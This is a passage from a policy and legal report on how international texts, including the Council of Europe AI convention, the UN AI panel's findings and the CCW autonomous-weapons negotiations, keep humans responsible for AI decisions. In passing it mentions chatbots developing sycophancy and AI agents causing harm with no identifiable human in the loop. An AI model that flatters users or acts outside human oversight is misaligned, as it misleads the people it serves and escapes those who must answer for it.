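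Each party must give an independent national body the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The agreement creates no new court. Someone in a Council of Europe state can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but must rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights and normally try every remedy at home first.

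### Companies, security services and armed forces

The hardest issue in the negotiations was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted to include them, while the United States and several allies wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies. Under the compromise in Article 3, the convention applies fully to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, which would include Ana's supplier if it ran the software for the office. For other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must also declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

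The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other measures but didn't name any. Ukraine's digital ministry plans to introduce HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, according to The Gaze's *Ukraine Signs Council of Europe’s Groundbreaking AI Convention*. If a private bank used the same software to refuse Ana a loan, it would have to meet the treaty's standards in Norway, while in Ukraine her position would depend on measures the government has yet to specify.

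On 15 May 2026, the EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. Ten weeks later it published the amending law that postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to December 2027. The declaration also mentions other EU law, so the GDPR fills part of the gap. Still, when a treaty commitment depends on another law, changing that law can weaken the commitment without any amendment to the treaty.

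National defence falls outside the convention, mainly because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from the organisation's work. The exception for national security is less complete. A state doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. An intelligence service could therefore use software to pick out travellers without following Article 14. Maven and Major Holt's munition would be completely outside the convention. If a police force bought targeting software from a defence company and used it for ordinary policing, the convention should apply, because the exceptions depend on how the software is used.

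### Whether the convention binds anyone yet

By December 2026 the convention had 21 signatories but was not in force. Its only known ratification was the EU's. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June. When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe explained that five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three Council of Europe members, and that it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the four remaining ratifications came before the end of December, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

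The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Getting three ratifications shouldn't be difficult if the governments want it, but more than two years after the convention opened for signature, none of them has ratified.

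A state that has signed the convention but not ratified it need only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, and is unlikely to ratify under President Trump. A claimant who sees her country among the signatories could easily think she has rights under the convention, so she should check whether it has also ratified.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

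The compact's promise of oversight led to an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the dialogue and put transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" on its agenda, in almost the compact's own words. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. The next is due in New York in May 2027.

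Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, gave the most exact statement of the principle at the session on accountability, according to an automatic UN transcript. He said that oversight "cannot be just a rubber stamp" and that an identified person must have the authority, competence, time and independence to do it, with power to alter or even stop the system. The AI Act's list leaves out time and independence, which Ana's caseworker and the Polish clerks lacked. Türk also warned that when AI carries out a decision without human involvement, responsibility "can disappear into the system".

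Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, called states the primary duty bearers but said that companies could not use the complexity of their systems as an excuse, and that responsibility extends from those who design foundation models to those who build them into products. In her view, the principles exist but still need to be implemented. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a Moroccan minister, was less sure that existing rights are enough. She pointed out that nobody can easily measure, or even perceive, how an algorithm manipulates a child's mind. This is a problem for a text like the convention, whose remedies depend on somebody noticing a violation.

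These were speeches, and the Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Governments' written statements also suggest that a stronger text would be hard to negotiate. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Türkiye, Japan or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human rights law. The article infers that the human rights approach divides governments. That may be right, but an omission from a short statement is weak evidence, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention, which has human rights in its title. According to the same article, access to AI technology was the most common theme, and many governments want a commitment on access more urgently than one on who answers for the technology's mistakes.

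### What the scientific panel found

Resolution 79/325 also set up a panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first findings appeared just before the Dialogue in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, and the panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". But at the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

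The panel's most useful finding on human responsibility is that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement that specifies when people intervene, what they can reverse and who is accountable. It adds that a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve outcomes, which agrees with the experiments on automation bias. The panel says people should concentrate on tasks that involve high uncertainty, context or ethical judgement, or that nobody can yet verify automatically. An office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch, but no international text requires it to do so or sets a rate that would count as adequate.

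The panel also said that private companies make many of the important decisions. They produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so they largely control choices about training data, safeguards and release, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel warned that AI agents can cause harm without an identifiable human in the loop, and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of who had operational control. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal had happened less than two weeks before the report came out, but OpenAI had not yet told anyone about it.

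The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including agreements and policies, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no measuring tools, and others record only inputs. The same criticism applies to the texts in the table. For example, a state can report to UNESCO that it has an AI ethics strategy without knowing how many people its software wrongly refused.

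### Salvaggio's criticism of the panel's definition

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the report's definition of AI undermines such findings. He compares four definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to people twice, at least implicitly, by saying that AI systems worked towards "human-defined objectives" and were designed to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored the reference to design. The panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or objectives. Salvaggio thinks this makes AI seem to come from nowhere, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission.

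He is right about the definition. The panel's next few lines use the word "human" only for the "human cultural traces", such as texts and images, from which models learn. Elsewhere, too, the panel sometimes leaves out the makers. It writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users, but companies trained those chatbots, in part on users' approval, and could have trained them differently. According to LexBlog, the Council of Europe's explanatory report lists anthropomorphising AI, as this wording does, among the things that may offend human dignity.

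But the claim in his title is too strong. The report refers to developers' decisions, calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and discusses the legal accountability of those who build and deploy AI. Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". He also traces the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk, but this is speculation, and 40 people broadly agreed on the text.

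A definition of a technology doesn't normally assign responsibility for it. A traffic law can define "car" without mentioning manufacturers and then make them liable for faulty brakes. The AI Act's definition names no company, but its later articles give the provider and the deployer separate duties. The panel, however, had no power to assign duties to anyone. When the OECD defended the 2023 wording, it explained that an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development, even when nobody has written them down. The panel could have added this in one sentence. Because a United Nations press release presents the report as a "shared scientific language", its choice of words matters more than in an ordinary study.

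For people in Ana's position, the bigger danger is that these definitions exclude some automated systems. The OECD's current version covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the panel's definition emphasises learning from data. Robodebt did neither, because it followed a rule that officials had written. A treaty on AI systems would therefore probably not have applied to it. Canada's directive avoids this problem by covering automated decisions made with any technology.

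### Following one clause into law

Salvaggio expects the panel's definition to shape policy for years. It is too early to know whether it will, but the history of the OECD's definition shows that this can happen. A US statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding. The full sentence matches the OECD's 2019 definition except for a comma. The statute doesn't cite the OECD, but the United States had endorsed the OECD's principles the year before, and a match of more than 20 words is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The statute also says that AI systems "perceive" their environments, so the verb was in national law five years before the panel used it.

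The OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, but the American statute did not change. Anyone who now cites the statute as an application of the OECD's principles is citing a version that the OECD has replaced.

The EU documents show the link more directly. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 also contained the phrase "human-defined objectives". The final Act of 2024 refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives", as the OECD's revised definition does, and its preamble explains that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. But the influence ran both ways, as the European Parliament had voted for that phrase in June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted it, while both were working on their texts.

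No such trail exists for human responsibility itself. The AI Act's oversight rules resemble UNESCO's call for human oversight, but the Commission had published its draft of Article 14 seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. Both texts drew on ideas that were common at the time, so the resemblance does not show that one influenced the other.

The AI Act came before the Council of Europe's convention, so the convention is not the origin of the EU's oversight rules. The two are formally linked because the EU's declaration names the Act as the means of applying the treaty to companies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) gives 1 August 2024 as the date when the Act entered into force, five weeks before the convention opened for signature. Some of the wording in the convention's explanatory report also seems to come from the Commission's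 2021 draft of the Act. The report's advice that overseers need competence, training and authority closely follows a passage in the draft's preamble.

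## Negotiating human responsibility for autonomous weapons

The civilian agreements do not cover Major Holt's munition, but diplomats in Geneva have discussed weapons like it since 2014. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), open to all the parties, does the drafting.

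No government in these talks seems to dispute that responsibility must stay with humans. But governments disagree about what this obliges them to do, and the wording on those obligations has changed repeatedly since 2019.

### The 2019 guiding principles

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under the second, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States agreed on this before they had agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the lack of a definition had hampered the talks.

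The principle starts from the same premise as the slide attributed to IBM, but it requires only that a human remain responsible and does not bar machines from deciding. A machine may therefore select the truck as long as somebody answers for the decision to use the machine. This attribution reading probably explains why the United States, Russia and China could all accept the principle.

The fourth principle requires accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, partly through "a responsible chain of human command and control". None of the eleven principles is legally binding.

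### Five paragraphs on accountability

In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Governments could therefore draft the contents of a treaty without committing to adopt one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote and repeatedly revised a "rolling text". The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts, called boxes, and Box V covers accountability in five paragraphs.

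| Paragraph | What it provides | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable, because neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to machines | It covers "their decisions" about the weapons |
| 2 | States must ensure individual accountability, including through a human chain of command | Only "in accordance with their obligations" under international humanitarian law (IHL) |
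| 3 | States should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training | "Should" |
| 4 | States must take steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction | The steps need only be "appropriate" |
| 5 | States must have effective mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, and to act on them | The mechanisms are "internal", with no deadline and no duty to publish |

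Paragraph 1 is clearer than the 2019 principle because it lists who is responsible. Including states is particularly useful because a state can owe reparation even when no individual is guilty. Paragraph 2 is narrower than its 2019 counterpart, which also covered developing and deploying the weapons as well as using them, and which referred to international law as a whole instead of IHL.

Like the 2019 principle, paragraph 1 makes people responsible for decisions and doesn't mention effects. If Holt takes every sensible precaution and her munition still kills a family in a logging truck, nobody is responsible for the deaths, as Sparrow feared, because she answers only for her decision to launch, which was reasonable.

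*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed paragraph 1 but argued that responsibility is meaningful only if humans have meaningful control over the weapon. That seems right for individuals but less so for states, which can compensate a victim's family whether or not anyone controlled the weapon.

Paragraph 5 matters most after a strike. It would not have applied to the strikes in Kunduz, Kabul and Minab, because humans selected or approved the targets. Even if it had applied, it would have changed little, because an armed force could investigate itself, take as long as it liked and keep the findings secret without breaching the paragraph's wording.

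### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

The main requirement in the December text for what happens before and during an attack is in Box III, under which "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The phrase is a compromise between states that want human control and others, notably the United States, that prefer the term "judgement".

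The phrase "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary. A warship under missile attack in the open sea has seconds to react and probably no civilians nearby, while Holt has a town next to her target. A fixed standard would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the town. But if each state decides for itself what the context calls for, it can call almost any arrangement appropriate. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reports that delegations were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

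The text limits this freedom by listing measures that states should take, among others:

- Commanders keep the weapon within a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives "due regard" to ethical considerations.
- The people responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
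- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, even by learning during the mission.
- Somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Holt could comply with the second measure by choosing the smaller search area. The third would prevent her munition from adding fuel trucks to its targets in flight. Because soldiers are not objects, the fifth, read literally, advises against autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants states to ban.

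The word "should" makes all five measures recommendations, but another paragraph of Box III partly backs the second with a rule prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. If Holt launched the munition with no limits, she would therefore risk breaking that rule as well as ignoring a recommendation.

The September 2026 draft changed the word order to "control and human judgement". On a strict reading, "human" now describes only the judgement. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The change would matter if a state later argued that software can exercise the control while a human exercises the judgement.

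### What states deleted in September

The GGE's final session began on 31 August 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the chair's draft unchanged or strengthen it. By 3 September the draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, which the December text had not. But the chair had removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

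That day, Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion, but most speakers were prepared to accept the draft as a package, according to transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway's delegate called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that any further weakening would make it hard to support.

On 4 September, the last day, American and Russian opposition put the outcome in doubt, as Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported. The chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and delegations continued in a closed session. *The Washington Post* later reconstructed the day from documents and three people who knew about the discussions. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI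 safeguards* (2026), a news agency's summary of that report, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries had. They secured three deletions:

- the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- the provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack

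The third deletion matters most for human responsibility, but the deleted requirement would also have been the hardest for military powers to accept. Holt's munition identifies a particular truck after she has launched it. If a human had to review that truck before the attack, the munition could no longer work autonomously. The provision might therefore have effectively banned most of the weapons the text was supposed to regulate, depending on its exact wording. Holt could easily have followed the same rule for the warehouse, where she has time to look at the evidence.

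Human Rights Watch identified further cuts, which IANS also summarises. The final report no longer mentioned the weapons' design and development, or explainability and traceability, and it narrowed the legal framework from international law to IHL. Without traceability, an investigator may be unable to show why the munition hit a truck. Leaving out design and development makes it easier to overlook an engineer who knew that the munition confused launchers with logging trucks.

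Neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the *Post*'s questions, so its report does not include their reasons for each deletion. Russia gave its general position a week later, in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate argued that existing law fully applies, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of control. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done by attacks. The United States also maintains that existing law is sufficient, and it prefers voluntary standards.

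When "predictable" and "reliable" were deleted from the draft, the negotiators could have borrowed the phrase "function as anticipated" from the American directive. A lawyer could defend the deletion by arguing that no weapon is perfectly predictable or reliable and that the draft apparently set no threshold, but the American phrase has no numerical threshold either.

### The adopted report

The GGE adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed. The table traces the main provisions, and its last column is based on delegates' statements and published accounts.

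| Matter | Principles, 2019 | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility stays with humans | It "must be retained" | States, parties and individuals "remain" responsible | Apparently kept |
| Human chain of command | For developing, deploying and using the weapons | For using them | Apparently kept |
| Legal review of new weapons | Must | Should | Must, according to Türkiye |
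| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | Not mentioned | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Not among the principles | "Due regard" | Deleted |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In the draft of 3 September, then deleted |
| Design and development | Covered | Covered | References deleted |

Peru praised the first two provisions in the draft of 3 September, and the chair told delegates a week later that the adopted elements included measures on responsibility and accountability. Türkiye listed six paragraphs that used "must", including paragraphs 41 and 42. Those two come near the end of the elements, where the chair placed accountability, so some of the duties in Box V probably kept their mandatory wording. Readers would need to check the report itself to see whether the duty to investigate incidents is one of them.

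The wording on legal reviews seems to have gone from "must" to "should" and back to "must", so the final night did not weaken every provision. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, despite the losses. But a post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, argued that the report does little more than repeat existing IHL.

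The accountability paragraphs apply only to weapons that fit the report's description of an autonomous weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. As the chair explained it, whether a weapon fits the description depends on whether personnel chose a specific group of targets or the weapon picks them from a category. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction, and Holt's munition is autonomous under both.

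The warehouse software seems to fall outside the description as long as Holt approves the strike. But EJIL: Talk! points out that "operating together" is looser than the earlier wording, which required the parts to be functionally integrated. If an army connected the warehouse software directly to the munition, the software could become part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

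### How Türkiye joined without accepting new law

Shortly before the closed session on 4 September, Türkiye's delegate read out a statement and asked for it to go on the record. The automatic United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on several understandings.

In Türkiye's view, the elements would create no new legal obligations. Wherever they used "must", they would only reflect duties a state already had, so their effect would differ from state to state. Türkiye mentioned in particular that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires parties to review new weapons. It also did not accept that the paragraphs reflected customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed. It held that "control and human judgement" would set no new standard and would not require constant direct control, and that the group's work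 should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

These conditions matter even though the document is not binding, because non-binding texts can become law in two ways. States can turn them into a treaty, or lawyers can cite them as evidence that states already regard a rule as customary law. Without the statement, a lawyer might argue in ten years that all 128 parties had accepted a duty to review autonomous weapons, because they had agreed that states "must" do so. Türkiye can now reply that it said at the time that it did not accept such a duty.

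The text is still useful despite the statement. States that have joined the protocol are still bound by its duties, and an officer in any army could use the measures as a checklist. Türkiye itself described the text as a "technical reference". But anyone who wants to hold a government to one of the "must" paragraphs has to find a treaty or customary rule that already binds that government. The number of states that joined the consensus is therefore a poor guide to how many accept the duties.

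### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what should follow. According to Automated Decision Research, 42 states were ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and more than 70 were a year later. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties among them. Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the opening day that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations.

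Løvold's highly critical newsletter account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), describes how the mandate changed during the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with the operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. Alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol" |
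| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
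| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. It also objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which were removed from the text along with "negotiate".

According to the legal news site Jurist, the GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it will be binding. Jurist links to the draft final document, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1, so a lawyer citing the mandate should quote the adopted version instead.

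Losing the word "negotiate" probably matters less than losing "protocol". In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty five years later. The verb did not prevent a treaty because the mandate specified a convention. The GGE has to produce an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a code of conduct or a political declaration.

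Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The new mandate is to draft an instrument, whereas the previous one was only to formulate elements of it. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both assessments are fair, but the step is small after more than ten years of talks, and a single state can still block a binding result in 2028.

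The consensus rule favoured the states that minded failure least. Governments that wanted a treaty needed an agreement by Saturday morning and Russia did not, so each hour of deadlock increased the pressure on the treaty's supporters to make concessions. Having more supporters hardly changed this. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but they had no more power to impose it than 42 states would have had.

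The consensus rule does keep the main military powers in the talks. Russia told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was the best place to discuss the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has an obvious reason to prefer a forum where it has a veto, but the states whose weapons a treaty was meant to control might not join one negotiated elsewhere.

### Routes outside the CCW

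UN General Assembly resolutions pass by majority vote, so no state can veto them, but they are not binding. More than 150 states supported resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons in December 2025, with the United States and Russia among the few against. In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly reaffirms that any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL must not be used. It also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances, and welcomes the GGE's work rather than trying to replace it.

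Another resolution deals with military AI in general, which can include software like the program that picked out Holt's warehouse. The resolution provided for a three-day meeting of states in 2026 to exchange views, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States argued that the resolution could lead to an "unwelcome and unhelpful" system of global governance.

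The Assembly can also adopt a treaty that a conference has failed to agree on. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the text by a vote less than a week later. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could try the same in 2028 if the GGE produces a good draft and one or two states reject it.

Governments have also made voluntary commitments at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit.

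| Commitment | Who joined | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts had not invited |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Ukraine | The United States, China |
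| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024, many of them American allies | China, Russia, India |

Under the Seoul blueprint, humans remain responsible for "the use and effects" of military AI, and responsibility can never pass to machines. This is probably the best version of an idea that runs through the CCW texts. The word "effects" covers the family in the logging truck, whom Box V arguably leaves out. The blueprint also applies to any military AI, so it would cover the warehouse software.

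Like the CCW texts, the Political Declaration calls for accountability through a responsible human chain of command, but it extends this to decision-support systems. An early version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 left that out.

Support for this route has fallen. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports 35 signatories for the 2026 meeting. According to the research institute SIPRI, the organisers had postponed that meeting from September 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* suggests that middle-sized powers should use REAIM to train one another and agree on rules, whether or not the United States and China take part. It proposes that REAIM take over training work "previously done"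 under the American declaration, a phrase that suggests Washington has let that work lapse.

Voluntary texts can still be useful to an investigator. If Holt's government endorsed the blueprint, a parliamentary committee could ask what the government has done to hold someone accountable for the effects of its software. But the government could withdraw its endorsement without breaking any law.

### Whether a treaty would add anything

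The best argument for a treaty is that existing law, even if it is useful, leaves each government to decide what the law requires. If two armies bought Holt's munition, one could let it search a square kilometre for ten minutes while the other let it search a province all night, and both could claim that their control was appropriate. At the preparatory meeting Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law.

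A treaty could set minimum requirements for limiting a mission and recording what happened. An investigator would then need to check only whether Holt's unit had set the required limits. A treaty would also be harder to abandon than a national policy, since a president can order a directive rewritten in 90 days but usually has to give formal notice to leave a treaty. It would bind every state that joined, including those that have stayed out of Additional Protocol I.

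In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to rely on them. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. Blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomy because they were a single kind of weapon with limited military value. Autonomy is a feature that many armies want and can add to almost any weapon.

Opponents argue that armies need to obey existing law before states write more of it. The law already required the attackers at Kunduz, Kabul and Minab to verify their targets, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered any of those strikes. A treaty could even do harm if manufacturers added a nominal human click to take a weapon outside its definition, just as the word "solely" in the GDPR encouraged offices to add a nominal human step. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a software update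 could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous overnight and an inspector might see no difference. If the main producers did not join, the treaty would mostly restrain armies that were already careful.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines supports both sides. A treaty without the major powers can change what many armies do, but its members may reconsider when a non-member threatens them. After states failed to agree on a ban within the CCW in 1996, a group of them negotiated one outside it. More than 160 states joined, though not the United States, Russia or China, and many members destroyed their stockpiles. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving.

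The objection that a nominal click could satisfy a requirement for human involvement is a reason to define that involvement carefully, as the EU's Court of Justice had to do in SCHUFA. A ban on whole weapons is harder to verify than rules on their use, which investigators can check against mission records. The opponents' strongest argument is about compliance, but it also supports creating a duty to investigate. If armed forces break existing law mainly because nobody finds out or publishes what happened, such a duty would help more than another prohibition.

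That duty need not depend on how autonomous a weapon was, and it wouldn't stop any army from buying one. When the GGE resumes in 2027, it could start from the paragraph on incidents in the December text and add requirements for an outside investigator, a deadline and publication, which the paragraph lacks.
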